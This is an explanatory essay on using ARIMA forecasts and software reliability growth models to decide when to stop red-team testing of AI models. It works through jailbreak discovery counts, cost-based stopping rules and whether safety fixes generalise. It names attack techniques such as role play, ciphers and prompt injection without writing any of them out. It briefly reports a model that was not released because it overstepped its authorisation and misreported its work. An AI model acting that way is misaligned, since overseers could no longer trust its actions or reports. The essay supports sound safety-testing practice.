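# ARIMA forecasts as a stopping rule for safety testing of AI models

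## The decision to stop testing and the argument for a forecast

Tests of a large program or an AI model almost never find everything that is wrong with it, so testers have to decide when to stop. A stopping rule is a condition for stopping that is fixed in advance. Some stopping rules rest on a forecast. Testers count the new faults they find each week, project the count forward, and stop when they expect too few new faults to justify more work. ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, is a standard family of statistical models for such projections. It forecasts a series of numbers from its past values and the errors of past forecasts. *iSENSE* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) applied ARIMA to tests of mobile apps. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, also go through long test campaigns, and their testers could forecast new faults in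 the same way.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a developer has a model in public use. A red team, a group whose job is to make the model fail, attacks it every week, looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Over six weeks the team reports 12, 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 new jailbreaks. If the number kept falling by about a quarter each week, the team would find roughly six more in the next month and nine more in total, however long it continued. The team costs $40,000 a week, and someone has to decide whether to keep testing.

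### Three decisions and the price of a mistake

The developer might use numbers like these to decide whether to end the test campaign and give the team other work, whether to keep the model in service, or, if the model were still in the laboratory, whether to release it. People can easily confuse these decisions in a meeting, but a mistake has different consequences in each.

Closing one campaign is the decision where a mistake does the least harm. A manager who stops too early misses a few findings that another week or two would have brought, but can start again, while one who stops too late pays for repeat findings. Wang and colleagues examined 218 app tests on a platform run by the Chinese company Baidu and found that, on average, 32% of the spending went on reports that arrived after the last new bug. Yang (2019) gave the same average for 636 projects. Both figures depend on hindsight,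 because nobody knows when a bug is reported that it will be the last, and "last" means only the last before the test closed.

Releasing a model too early exposes all its remaining faults to everyone who uses it, including people who want to exploit them. Fixing a fault also takes time, and failures can recur until the fix is made. One prediction method in the IEEE's recommended practice on software reliability (2008) assumes that a failure will recur between two and five times in the field before it is repaired, depending on how mature the developer's process is. A jailbreak posted on a public forum can recur far more often than that.

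Delaying a release also has drawbacks. *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990) weighs the business lost by testing longer against the unhappy customers and field repairs that result from releasing too early. Delaying a frontier model can also harm public security. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held up parts of the development and release of its model Astra for several weeks in 2026 while it strengthened protections against cyber misuse. Defenders who could have used the model to find and fix vulnerabilities had to wait too.

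A developer decides every day to keep a model in service, often without noticing. If the model has a fault, harm accumulates until the fault is fixed. Withdrawing a sound model cuts off people who have built their work around it. Adding safeguards and monitoring is a middle option, but it has drawbacks too. OpenAI expected Astra's extra checks to sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring the model's tool use as a "significant compute cost".

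### What testers count

The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines the practice as organised testing for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the help of AI developers. Both people and programs do this work. In a bug bounty, the developer also pays outsiders for the flaws they find. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that consistently gets past a model's safeguards across many topics, on a system the company had not yet released.

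Several people often report the same failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) dealt with this by promising its full reward only to the first person whose single prompt got the model to answer all five of the program's biological safety questions. In crowdtesting, a company pays many outside workers to try an app and file reports. A project manager checks whether each report contains a real bug and whether somebody has already reported it, and only new, real bugs count. The equivalent unit for an AI model is the finding, which is one distinct failure, however many people report it.

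Testers count findings over a window, a fixed block of test effort such as 100 reports or one week. The choice of window affects the forecast. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Crowdtesting*, got much poorer predictions when they grouped reports by time than when they grouped them by number, because most app tests stay open for only a few days and reports arrive unevenly. The red team in the example counts by the week. If two of its five members were on holiday in week six, that week's count of three findings partly reflects their absence.

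The cumulative discovery curve plots the running total of findings against effort or time. For the red team, the total goes 12, 22, 29, 34, 38, 41, so the curve is steep at first and then flattens. Its slope is the number of new findings per window, which is what a forecaster tries to predict. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar measure for automated red teaming, a "discovery rate" of unique, validated vulnerabilities per unit of time. Its five other measures include severity and the range of threat types covered.

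### The argument for stopping on a forecast

Most stopping rules in use are cruder than a forecast. Managers on the Baidu platform typically closed a test after a fixed period, such as five days, or a fixed number of workers, such as 400. The automated red-teaming run in *ARES* (2026) ends by default once it has collected 4,000 successful attacks or made 15,000 attempts. For fuzzing, in which a program feeds another program endless generated inputs to see what breaks it, Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, described the choice of when to quit as mostly a judgement call that takes experience and guesswork. A forecast at least responds to what the testing is turning up. The argument for relying on one has five premises:

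1. Fixed stock: the system contains a finite set of faults, and repairs do not replenish it.
2. Stable target: the system stays the same while testers study it and afterwards.
3. Stable search: the testers' effort and skill keep their pattern.
4. Representative tests: users run into failures in the way that testers do.
5. Counts track harm: if testers can expect few further findings, users can expect little further harm.

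It follows that testing should stop when the forecast puts the worth of further findings below the cost of getting them.

Dalal and Mallows gave this conclusion an exact form in 1988, and *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) works through it with simulated data. In the simplest version, every undiscovered bug has the same chance, μ, of turning up on any given day. A day of testing costs f, and catching a bug before release saves c compared with fixing it later. If R bugs remain, another day of testing should find about μR of them and save cμR. Testing is worth its cost while cμR exceeds f, so it should stop when R has fallen to f/(cμ).

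In the worked example, a day of testing costs five times what catching one bug early saves, and μ is about 0.019. The rule stops the test on day 82, with 989 bugs found and an estimated 261 remaining (the simulation started with 1,250). If catching one bug early saved as much as a day of testing costs, testing would continue under the same formula until about 52 bugs remained. The rule leaves as many bugs as the costs make tolerable, rather than trying to remove them all. This is sensible when a leftover bug means a repair bill, but much less so when it could mean a disaster.

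For the red team, the same calculation gives about $18,000 per finding, since next week's testing costs $40,000 and is forecast to produce a little over two findings. Whether that is worth spending depends on what the findings are. OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology to $50,000 in July 2026, so one finding of that kind would justify the week's cost, while two prompts that make the model swear would not.

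### Where the premises come from, and where they already strain

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, argued in *AI Red Teaming* that AI systems are a type of software, so methods for testing them belong within established software testing practice. That is a fair reason to try the argument for a forecast on a language model, but it does little to support that argument's premises, which software engineers have doubted for decades in their own field.

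Wood (1997), in *Software reliability growth models*, compared the usual assumptions of these models with practice at the computer maker Tandem. The models assumed that the total number of defects was constant, but programmers added new code during the system test, which could add defects. The models also assumed that the tests' power to find defects was constant, but it varied. Wood and other practitioners kept using the models because they were easy to apply and the results seemed reasonable, though they worried about how inaccurate the models might be. According to the textbook chapter *Reliability growth models*, a fix can also introduce a fault that users will hit more often than the one it removed. Dalal and McIntosh (1994), in *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code*, called frozen code during testing a "common and usually unwarranted assumption".

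A search may not stay stable even when testers keep up their effort. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an automated attacker learned from its own results over 12 rounds. Its attacks became 37% to 39% less varied (the drop was somewhat smaller after correcting for attack length), while its success rate stayed above the starting level. An attacker that narrows its search like this can run short of new findings while the model remains as easy to break as before.

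IEEE's standard includes the fourth premise as a caveat. Programs improve during testing as engineers remove the defects that the tests expose, so engineers say that "software learns to pass its tests." According to the standard, this benefits users as long as the tests represent what users actually do. The fifth premise looks weakest in *A cost-benefit stopping criterion for statistical testing*, which drops the count of remaining faults. Its rule estimates the number of field failures from the system's reliability, the number of units deployed and how heavily people will use them, then compares the cost of those failures with the cost of more testing.

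### Why the argument suits a mobile app

All five premises are close enough to true for an ordinary app. The app has a limited number of screens and functions. Crowdworkers usually test one build for a few days, so neither the code nor the crowd changes much. They use the app on their own phones, much as customers will. The typical bug is a nuisance that the next update can fix, so a bug count is a passable guide to the damage.

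The discovery curves mostly support this. Wang and colleagues (2018) sorted the 218 Baidu tests by the shape of the curve, and called a curve flat once 20 reports in a row had revealed no new bugs. In 51.8% of the tests, the curve rose and then stayed flat. In another 39.5%, it rose slightly after the flat stretch, so stopping early would have missed only a few bugs. In the remaining 8.7% (19 tests), it rose steeply after the flat stretch, so stopping early would have missed many. Stopping too soon in about one test in eleven is tolerable here, because a whole test cost the platform about 3,000 yuan in payments to workers.

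### Which decision needs which premises

Closing a testing campaign requires the fewest assumptions, because the forecast only has to predict what the team will find. If the red team is going to find two more jailbreaks next week, it matters little to the budget whether the model has few left or the team has run out of ideas. In either case, the money would be better spent elsewhere, perhaps on a different team. The reason for the decline is crucial to a release decision, which depends on how the model will behave with users outside the team.

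| Premise | Closing a campaign | Releasing a model | Keeping it in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stock | Only over the next few windows | Needed: few findings ahead must mean few faults left | Needed through every later repair |
| Stable target | Only over the next few windows | The released version must match the tested one | Needed for as long as the model runs |
| Stable search | The team's pattern must continue, fatigue included | The decline must come from the model and not from a weaker search | Needed, and outsiders' skill must not outgrow the testers' |
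| Representative tests | Not needed | Needed | Needed, though reports from real use can partly stand in |
| Counts track harm | The count must track what a finding is worth to the developer | Needed | Needed, even as people find new uses |

A release decision may also not depend on the count. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in how it reported its work to users (Ayobami, 2026, *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns*). A developer could learn this from a handful of findings, and the objection would have stood even if the discovery curve had been falling.

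The premises are hardest to satisfy for a deployed model, because they have to hold for a period with no end date. Deployment also produces a record of what goes wrong when real people use the model, which a laboratory test cannot provide. A developer that collects those reports can check a forecast against them each week, provided that users notice the failures and that people who cause them deliberately report them.

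## How ARIMA forecasts new findings

The red team forecast nine more jailbreaks using the rule of thumb that the weekly count would keep falling by about a quarter. ARIMA replaces this rule with a model that a computer can fit to the counts. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the team found nine jailbreaks in its second week instead of ten. Its counts are then 12, 9, 7, 5, 4 and 3, for a total of 40.

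### Differencing

Statisticians call a series stationary if its mean, its variance and the correlations between its values stay the same over time. Forecasters want this kind of stability because any prediction has to assume that something does not vary with time, as the textbook chapter *Stationary Processes* points out. The red team's running total (12, 21, 28, 33, 37, 40) is not stationary, because it only rises.

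ARIMA can handle a discovery curve. According to *Linear Nonstationary Models*, O'Reilly's online chapter of Box and Jenkins's textbook *Time Series Analysis*, ARIMA is meant for series that behave as if they had no fixed mean, and it requires only that "some suitable difference" of the series be stationary. Differencing replaces a series with the changes between successive values, so one round turns the discovery curve back into the weekly counts.

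If the weekly counts are not stationary either, a forecaster can difference them again, which gives −3, −2, −2, −1 and −1. Forecasters almost never need a third round, according to OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook. Too many rounds create patterns that were not in the data. Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* notes that most forecasting methods assume only that a series can be made approximately stationary.

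ARIMA also requires its coefficients, the numbers that describe how each window depends on earlier ones, to stay constant throughout the data and the forecast period. A structural break, such as a new version of the model under test, can change them abruptly.

The red team's counts fall from 12 to 3, so they hardly look stationary. The forecast depends heavily on how the forecaster treats this decline. The forecaster can treat the counts as a stationary series that started far above its long-run mean and is returning to it, or decide that they have no fixed mean and difference them again.

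### The equation

Statisticians label the model ARIMA(p, d, q), where d is the number of rounds of differencing. In the form that OTexts gives, with slightly different notation, the equation is:

x(t) = c + φ1·x(t−1) + … + φp·x(t−p) + θ1·ε(t−1) + … + θq·ε(t−q) + ε(t)

- t is the number of the window.
- x(t) is the value for window t after differencing. With d = 1, it is the number of new findings in that window.
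- c is a constant.
- φ1 to φp are the autoregressive coefficients, the weights on the last p values.
- ε(t) is the error in window t, the gap between the actual value and what the model would have forecast one window earlier. The errors should be white noise, meaning that they average zero and are unrelated to one another.
- θ1 to θq are the moving-average coefficients, the weights on the last q errors.

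The autoregressive part carries the recent level of findings forward. If p is 1, φ1 is 0.75 and everything else is zero, next week's forecast is three quarters of this week's count. If this week's count is 3, the forecast is 2.25. The forecast for the week after uses 2.25 in place of the unobserved count, which gives 1.69, and the following week's forecast is 1.27. A coefficient closer to 1 would slow the decline.

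The moving-average part adjusts the forecast for recent errors. Suppose the person who removes duplicates falls behind, so two of this week's jailbreaks go into next week's count. This week's count is then two below the forecast, an error of −2, and next week's count will probably be too high. With θ1 at −0.5, that error adds one finding to next week's forecast. Nobody knows the future errors, so the forecaster sets them to zero. Despite its name, this part does not smooth a curve by averaging neighbouring points.

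"Integrated" refers to the last step, which reverses the differencing. The forecaster adds the predicted findings to the latest running total to extend the discovery curve.

The constant, c, determines where the forecast curve goes in the long run. In a model with one autoregressive coefficient, c equals the long-run mean multiplied by (1 − φ1), so a coefficient of 0.75 and a constant of 0.25 imply that findings will settle at one per window. According to OTexts, the forecast total levels off with one round of differencing and no constant, and eventually follows a straight line with either one round and a constant or two rounds and no constant.

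### Choosing the orders and checking the fit

Forecasters often let software choose p, d and q. OTexts describes a version of Hyndman and Khandakar's procedure, which chooses d first. It runs the KPSS test, which assumes the data are stationary, and differences the data until the test no longer rejects that assumption. It then fits a few simple models, picks the one with the best score, and tries small changes to it until none improves the score.

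The score is the corrected Akaike information criterion, or AICc:

AICc = −2 log L + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(T − k − 1)

Here L is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the data are under the fitted model. T is the number of observations, and k is the number of quantities the software estimated, including the variance of the errors. Lower scores are better, so the terms with k penalise complicated models.

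The penalty is severe with six observations. A model with one autoregressive coefficient and no constant has k = 2 and a penalty of 8. Adding a constant raises k to 3 and the penalty to 18, so the software will include the constant only if it makes the data about 150 times more probable. It will therefore nearly always leave the constant out, and with one round of differencing the forecast will level off. A manager could easily mistake that plateau for evidence from the testing, but six weeks of data could hardly have produced any other forecast.

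After choosing a model, the forecaster checks its residuals, the errors left over after fitting. If they are still correlated, the model has missed a pattern and needs revising. This check is also weak in a short campaign, because it can detect only a very strong leftover pattern. A correlation is usually distinguished from chance if it exceeds 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of observations. With six observations, that threshold is 0.8.

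Sources disagree about how many observations are enough. *ARIMA Procedure*, from the manual for the statistical software SAS, recommends at least 30, because estimates from fewer might be poor. OTexts' *Some practical forecasting issues* finds no justification for that figure. The number needed depends on how noisy the data are and how many parameters the model has. The only theoretical minimum is more observations than parameters, though in practice forecasters usually need substantially more. For example, the chapter reports running an automatic ARIMA program on 144 series from a forecasting competition, all with fewer than 20 observations. The program chose a model with no coefficients for 54 of the series and a model with one coefficient for another 73.

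The red team would need about seven months to collect 30 weekly counts. It could get 30 points sooner by counting every day, but its 40 findings would then average little more than one a day.

### Nine, 26 or 60 more findings

Suppose the team wants a forecast for the next 20 weeks. The table gives the results of three simple models, all starting from the latest count of 3. AR(1) is an autoregressive model with one coefficient. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus a random error, so the forecast for every future week is the latest count.

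| Model of weekly findings | ARIMA model of the running total | Next week | Next 20 weeks | Long-run total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), coefficient 0.75, long-run mean 0 | (1,1,0), c = 0 | 2.25 | 9 | Levels off at 49 |
| AR(1), coefficient 0.75, long-run mean 1 | (1,1,0), c = 0.25 | 2.5 | 26 | Rises by 1 a week |
| Random walk | (0,2,0), c = 0 | 3 | 60 | Rises by 3 a week |

With a long-run mean of zero, the weekly forecasts are 3 × 0.75, 3 × 0.75² and so on, which add up to just under 9 findings over 20 weeks. With a mean of 1, only the excess above 1 shrinks. The 20 weeks contribute one finding each, and the initial excess of 2 adds about six more, for a total of about 26. The random walk forecast stays at 3 findings a week, for a total of 20 × 3 = 60.

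The six counts are some evidence against the random walk, which would have forecast too many findings in each of the last five weeks. They barely distinguish between the model with mean zero, which forecasts 9 findings, and the model with mean 1, which forecasts 26. In those five weeks, the first would have missed by at most a quarter of a finding and the second by at most half a finding. Estimating the coefficient and the constant by least squares, which minimizes the squared errors, gives a coefficient of 0.75 and a constant of 0.07. The standard error on the constant is about 0.30, so the constant of 0.25 that leads to 26 findings is within one standard error of the estimate.

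Even with the mean fixed at zero, the forecast depends on how the model is fitted. Least squares gives a coefficient of about 0.76 and a forecast of nine for the next 20 weeks. The software that OTexts uses fits by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the data most probable. In its exact form, that calculation includes the first count. A stationary series with a mean of zero and tiny errors would almost never start at 12, so the best-fitting coefficient rises to about 0.97 and the forecast to about 46. On a long series, the two methods would give nearly the same answer.

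*Prediction Intervals* (Jarvis, 2015) describes a related problem in financial risk modelling. When data are limited, fitting tools may select a model whose forecasts quickly return to the middle of the historical range, even though the forecaster may have little evidence that the series behaves that way.

The forecasts differ much less over a short period. Next week's findings would cost about $18,000 each with a mean of zero, as before, $16,000 with a mean of 1 and $13,000 with the random walk. A manager deciding whether to pay for one more week could accept that difference. Further testing would show which forecast was better, but slowly. Over another eight weeks, the model with mean zero would predict about 8 further findings and the model with mean 1 about 13, and the actual count could easily differ from either forecast by three through chance alone.

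### Why the plateau is not a count of faults

ARIMA's equation has no term for the number of problems still to be found, whereas the simple version of Dalal and Mallows's stopping rule includes R, the number of bugs still in the program. Pollock, in *The Analytic Form of the Forecast Function*, derives the level at which the forecast total settles when findings follow an AR(1) with no constant. This level is the latest total minus φ1 times the previous total, all divided by (1 − φ1). For the red team, that is (40 − 0.75 × 37)/0.25, or 49. If the team had found only 1 problem in the last week instead of 3 because half its members were ill, the formula would have given 41, even though the model would have been just as easy to break.

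The plateau estimates the number of faults if each one has the same weekly chance of being found, as in Dalal and Mallows's simple version. If that chance is one in four, the expected count falls by a quarter each week, and a forecast of 2.25 findings next week implies that 9 faults remain. But the equal chance is an assumption about the system and the testers, and fitting ARIMA to the counts does not test it.

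Suppose instead that the system also contains 1,000 obscure faults, each with one chance in a thousand of being found in a given week. Together they would add about one finding a week for years. The early counts would look much the same, because most early findings would come from the easy faults. The forecast of 26 findings could then be almost exactly right, but more than 970 of the obscure faults would still be undiscovered after the 20 weeks.

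*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes iSENSE, an app-testing system that uses ARIMA to forecast new bugs per group of reports and a separate method, capture-recapture, to estimate the total number of bugs. Capture-recapture estimates the size of a hidden population from how often the same members turn up in separate samples. In the paper's example, six samples of reports contained 12 distinct bugs. Because seven of these had appeared in only one sample, the method put the total at 24. iSENSE uses ARIMA to estimate how many more reports it would take to reach a chosen share of the estimated total.

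### How wide the forecast interval should be

Software usually reports a forecast with an interval that should contain the actual value 95% of the time. For the next window, the interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the residuals. The interval widens further ahead because errors accumulate, and for a running total it never stops widening. To get an interval for the sum of 20 weekly forecasts, OTexts recommends simulating thousands of possible futures and taking the range from the simulated sums. Adding up the ends of the weekly intervals would give the wrong range because the errors are correlated.

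For the model with mean zero, the residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.22 and the interval for the next 20 weeks runs from 2 to 16 findings. The six counts could not rule out the model that predicts 26 findings, but the interval excludes 26 because the calculation assumes that the chosen model is true. O'Reilly's *Forecasting*, another chapter of Box and Jenkins's textbook, openly makes the same simplification because errors in estimating the parameters have no serious effect unless there are few data points, as there certainly are here with six.

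Intervals tend to be too narrow even on longer series. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* lists four sources of uncertainty: random error, the parameter estimates, the choice of model and whether the process will continue as before. Standard calculations generally cover only random error. In a test of exponential smoothing, a different family of forecasting models, intervals meant to contain 95% of the values held back from fitting contained between 71% and 87%. ARIMA intervals omit the same sources of uncertainty. Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998) likewise notes that forecasts often do worse on new data than their fit to the old data would suggest. A tester who stops only when the upper end of the interval is low should therefore expect to stop too early more often than the stated 5% implies.

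### Whole numbers and small counts

The usual interval also assumes normally distributed errors, so it allows fractions and negative numbers. According to OTexts, this hardly matters when every count is at least 100, but small counts need other methods. Counts in test campaigns are usually well below 100. Wang and colleagues studied 218 app tests, which found an average of 26 distinct bugs each over the whole test.

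The red team's six counts are smoother than real data would usually be. If jailbreaks turn up independently of one another, a week with an expected count of 2.25 has a standard deviation of 1.5. A 95% interval based on the normal distribution runs from −0.7 to 5.2 for that week, but the count cannot be negative, and there is about a one-in-ten chance that it will be zero. This noise also affects the long forecast. With a coefficient of 0.75 and a mean of zero, the expected number of further findings is always three times the latest count. If chance had made the last count 1 or 5 instead of 3, the forecast would have been 3 or 15 instead of 9.

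Some models even forecast that the running total will fall. The weekly count dropped by an average of 1.8 per week over the six weeks. Extending that trend in a straight line gives 1.2 findings next week, −0.6 the week after, and a running total of −278 in 20 weeks. An ARIMA model with two rounds of differencing and a constant would produce this forecast, but the software in OTexts does not permit that model.

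A common remedy is to forecast the logarithm of the counts, which keeps the forecasts positive. This works well here, where the counts fall by about 24% a week on average, which again gives about nine more findings. But zero has no logarithm, so the method fails the first time the team has a week with no findings, which is when a manager would most want a forecast.

Croston's method, which businesses use for products that sell only occasionally, can handle zeros. It forecasts the size of the non-zero counts and the gaps between them separately, then divides the first by the second. Its serious flaw for a stopping rule is that it updates only when a new non-zero count arrives, so a team could go 30 weeks without a finding and the forecast would not change.

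Statisticians have also built models for counts. O'Reilly's *A First Approach for Modeling Time Series of Counts* introduces one that McKenzie proposed in 1985 as a whole-number version of the AR(1). In its usual form, each finding in one week has a fixed chance of leading to another in the next, and a random number of new findings is added to these. Real findings can come in bunches, for instance when one tester discovers a trick and the others try variations on it, so the counts vary more than they would if the discoveries were independent. *INGARCH Models for Count Time Series* (Weiss, 2018) covers models that suit such counts, and *tscount* (Liboschik, Fokianos and Fried, 2017) provides free software for fitting count models.

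These models describe the uncertainty better. If each of the red team's findings has a 75% chance of leading to another the next week and no fresh ones arrive, McKenzie's model gives a 95% range of 1 to 24 further findings in the long run, without negative numbers or fractions. The average forecast is still nine. If one fresh finding arrives every four weeks on average, the forecast for 20 weeks rises back to 26. The team still has only six counts to estimate how often fresh findings arrive.

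## Whether a language model has a fixed stock of faults

ARIMA forecasts findings without assuming anything about how many faults exist. Software reliability growth models, an older family of methods, do make such an assumption. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists the assumptions of the best-known one, the Goel-Okumoto model: the expected number of failures is finite however long testing lasts, every undetected fault has the same constant chance of turning up in any short period, and programmers repair each fault perfectly as soon as it appears. Together, these assumptions describe a fixed stock of faults that shrinks as testing finds them.

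### The Goel-Okumoto curve and its release rules

Let a be the expected total number of faults, b the rate at which testers find each one, and m(t) the expected number found by time t. New findings arrive at b times the number of faults left:

dm/dt = b(a − m(t)), which gives m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Suppose a program has 100 faults and b is 0.1 a week. After t weeks, about 100e^(−0.1t) faults remain. A manager willing to release the program with five faults can stop testing after ln(20)/0.1, or about 30 weeks.

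The red team's six weekly counts fit this curve well, with a = 48 and b = 0.29. The ceiling, a, is close to the 49 at which one of the ARIMA forecasts levelled off, but in this model it estimates the number of jailbreaks in the system.

A manager may care more about failures after release than about faults left in the code. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) gives the chance that a program released at time T runs for a further period x without failing:

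R = exp(−[m(T + x) − m(T)])

In the example, a program released after 30 weeks has a 62% chance of getting through its first week without a failure, if users put it under the same strain as the testers did. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 52 weeks of testing.

Goel and Okumoto also derived a release date from costs. In the version that Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, set out, a fault costs c1 to fix during testing and c2 after release, and each week of testing costs c3. The cheapest time to stop is:

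T = (1/b) ln(ab(c2 − c1)/c3)

If ab(c2 − c1) is no greater than c3, the formula gives a testing time of zero. If testing costs $40,000 a week and a fault costs $80,000 more to fix after release than before, the 30-week date is the cheapest.

At that date the number of faults left is c3/(b(c2 − c1)), which is the threshold f/(cμ) from Dalal and Mallows's rule written with different symbols. Goel and Okumoto's formula needs an estimate of a, whereas Dalal and Mallows compare the number of bugs found so far with a threshold that rises over time. According to *When Should One Stop Testing Software?*, testing stops once this rising threshold, (f/c)(e^(μt) − 1)/μ, reaches the number found. In the simulated example the threshold was about 995 on day 82, just above the 989 bugs found. The rule still assumes that each program starts with some fixed number of bugs, even though the testers never learn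 that number.

### When repairs add faults

Kapur, Gupta and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of Introduction of Fault and Imperfect Debugging on Release Time*, drop the assumption of perfect repair. A programmer may fail to remove a fault, or may remove it and put in a new one. If p is the chance that an attempted repair works and α is the average number of new faults per fault removed, the expected number removed by time t is:

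a/(1 − α) × (1 − e^(−bp(1−α)t))

The ceiling rises from a to a/(1 − α) and is approached more slowly. The table applies this to the program with 100 faults, assuming that every attempted repair works.

| New faults per repair (α) | Total repairs eventually needed | Weeks until 5 faults remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 125 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 1 | No limit | Never |

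When α is 1, each repair adds one new fault for the one it removes, so the program always has 100 faults and testers find ten a week for as long as they look. When α is above 1, repairs add more faults than they remove, and the program gets steadily worse.

Kapur and colleagues fitted their model to 136 failures of a command and control system and estimated α at about 0.013, which would mean that repairs rarely introduce new faults. But the fit is weak evidence for this, because the four parameters affect the curve only through its ceiling and its speed, so many combinations fit equally well. A program with 100 faults, b at 0.1 and α at 0.5 produces the same curve as one with 200 faults, b at 0.05 and perfect repairs. To measure α, a team has to trace new faults back to the repairs that caused them.

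Some software engineers stopped assuming that a program has a finite number of faults. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) assumes infinitely many, because repairs can add faults or leave old ones partly in place. A few faults cause failures often and the rest cause them increasingly rarely, with rates that fall in a geometric sequence. Suppose the worst fault causes a failure in 1% of uses and each later fault is half as frequent as the last. All the faults together then cause failures in only 2% of uses, and fixing the ten worst reduces that to about 0.002%. A system with infinitely many faults can therefore be very reliable if the rates fall quickly enough.

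The forecast does change, though. The Musa-Okumoto model, which Awasthi and Chaudhary also describe, has a logarithmic curve that slows down but never levels off. Suppose this curve also starts at ten findings a week and reaches 95 findings by week 30, like the Goel-Okumoto example. Over the following 30 weeks, the Goel-Okumoto model forecasts about 5 more findings and the Musa-Okumoto model about 30. At week 10, the Goel-Okumoto total is 63 and the Musa-Okumoto total is 54, a gap not much larger than chance alone could produce.

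### What counts as one fault

These models count faults that a programmer could, in principle, find in the code. A language model's failures can't be traced to a faulty line of code, so testers count the failures themselves and group them as best they can.

Testers first need to agree on what a failure is. In traditional software it is a violation of a specification, but language models have no explicit specification, and according to *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), what counts as a failure varies with the application and the people involved. OpenAI ran into this problem when GPT-5.5 got a low score for hateful content. It investigated and traced the score to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

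A failure may also appear on one attempt and not on the next, because a language model's choice of words is partly random. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Another model judged each answer to be a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, got different verdicts on different attempts. Some of this variation came from the judge, and larger models may be more consistent.

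Randomness in a model's answers makes repairs hard to verify. If a prompt gets a harmful answer one time in 20, a tester who tries it once will miss the failure 95% of the time. A tester who tries it ten times after a repair has a 60% chance of seeing no harmful answers even if the repair did nothing.

Testers then have to decide which failures are the same. Larsen removed near-duplicate requests by comparing their text, with a similarity threshold of 0.9. That is reasonable for cleaning a data set but would be a poor way to count weaknesses, because requests about two different poisons may differ by one word, while the same request in English and in Welsh has almost no text in common.

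Suppose a red team finds four successful prompts a week for six weeks. All 24 are worded differently, but they use only three techniques (role play, a rare language and a cipher) on four forbidden topics.

| What counts as one finding | New findings in weeks 1 to 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Each wording | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 24 |
| Each pairing of a technique with a topic | 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0 | 11 |
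| Each technique | 2, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

A forecaster who counts wordings would expect four more findings next week and keep testing. One who counts pairings would expect the campaign to be nearly over, and one who counts techniques would have been tempted to stop in week 4. Changing the counting rule mid-campaign is worse. If the team counts wordings for three weeks and techniques after that, its counts are 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the curve flattens even though neither the model nor the testing has changed.

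The most sensible unit for a stopping rule is probably whatever one repair removes, because the growth models subtract one fault for each successful repair. If an update stops role play from working on any topic, role play was one fault. If the update works only for the topics in its training examples, each pairing of role play with a topic was a separate fault. The team can't know which is true until it has made and tested the repair.

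### Do safety fixes generalise?

Some fixes also work on cases other than the ones that prompted them. *SecureCAI* (2026) describes a language model assistant for cybersecurity staff, trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attacks from categories absent from its training succeeded 7.9% of the time, compared with 50.5% against a model trained by a standard method based on written principles. A team that counted each of those categories as a separate fault would have overestimated the number of repairs it needed.

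Developers can also greatly improve one kind of behaviour with a targeted update. In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users in distress. It reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. Since 20% to 35% of the poor responses remained, the update seems to have made the fault less frequent rather than removed it.

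A smaller change might have fewer side effects. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Chen and colleagues leave the model unchanged and add a short learned prefix to its inputs to steer it towards the behaviour of a safer model. For LLaMA-2, the prefix adds only 0.003% to the number of parameters. They designed it for the period between major releases, when a deployed model has known gaps and retraining would be slow and expensive.

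Most of the evidence for side effects comes from changes to the model itself. In *From Defender to Devil?*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) measured how defences affected safety, fairness and privacy in 14 defended models, covering 12 defence strategies. Defences against one risk often changed the others, sometimes for the better. Fairness defences made privacy leaks significantly worse, while privacy defences had little effect on fairness or improved it. Meng and colleagues trace these effects to neurons that influence two risks in opposite directions, so adjusting for one disturbs the other.

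Repairing one fault in a language model can add another, and a discovery curve can easily fail to show the new fault. If a red team looks only for jailbreaks, and the fix for a jailbreak makes the model leak personal data, the weekly count of jailbreaks falls just as it would after a perfect repair.

Regressions in commercial models are harder to establish. In OpenAI's safety tests, GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 for harassment, up from the previous model's 0.790, but its score for extremism fell to 0.925 from a perfect 1.000. OpenAI reported that the declines in most categories were not statistically significant. Changes of this size in both directions are consistent with a few new faults or with none.

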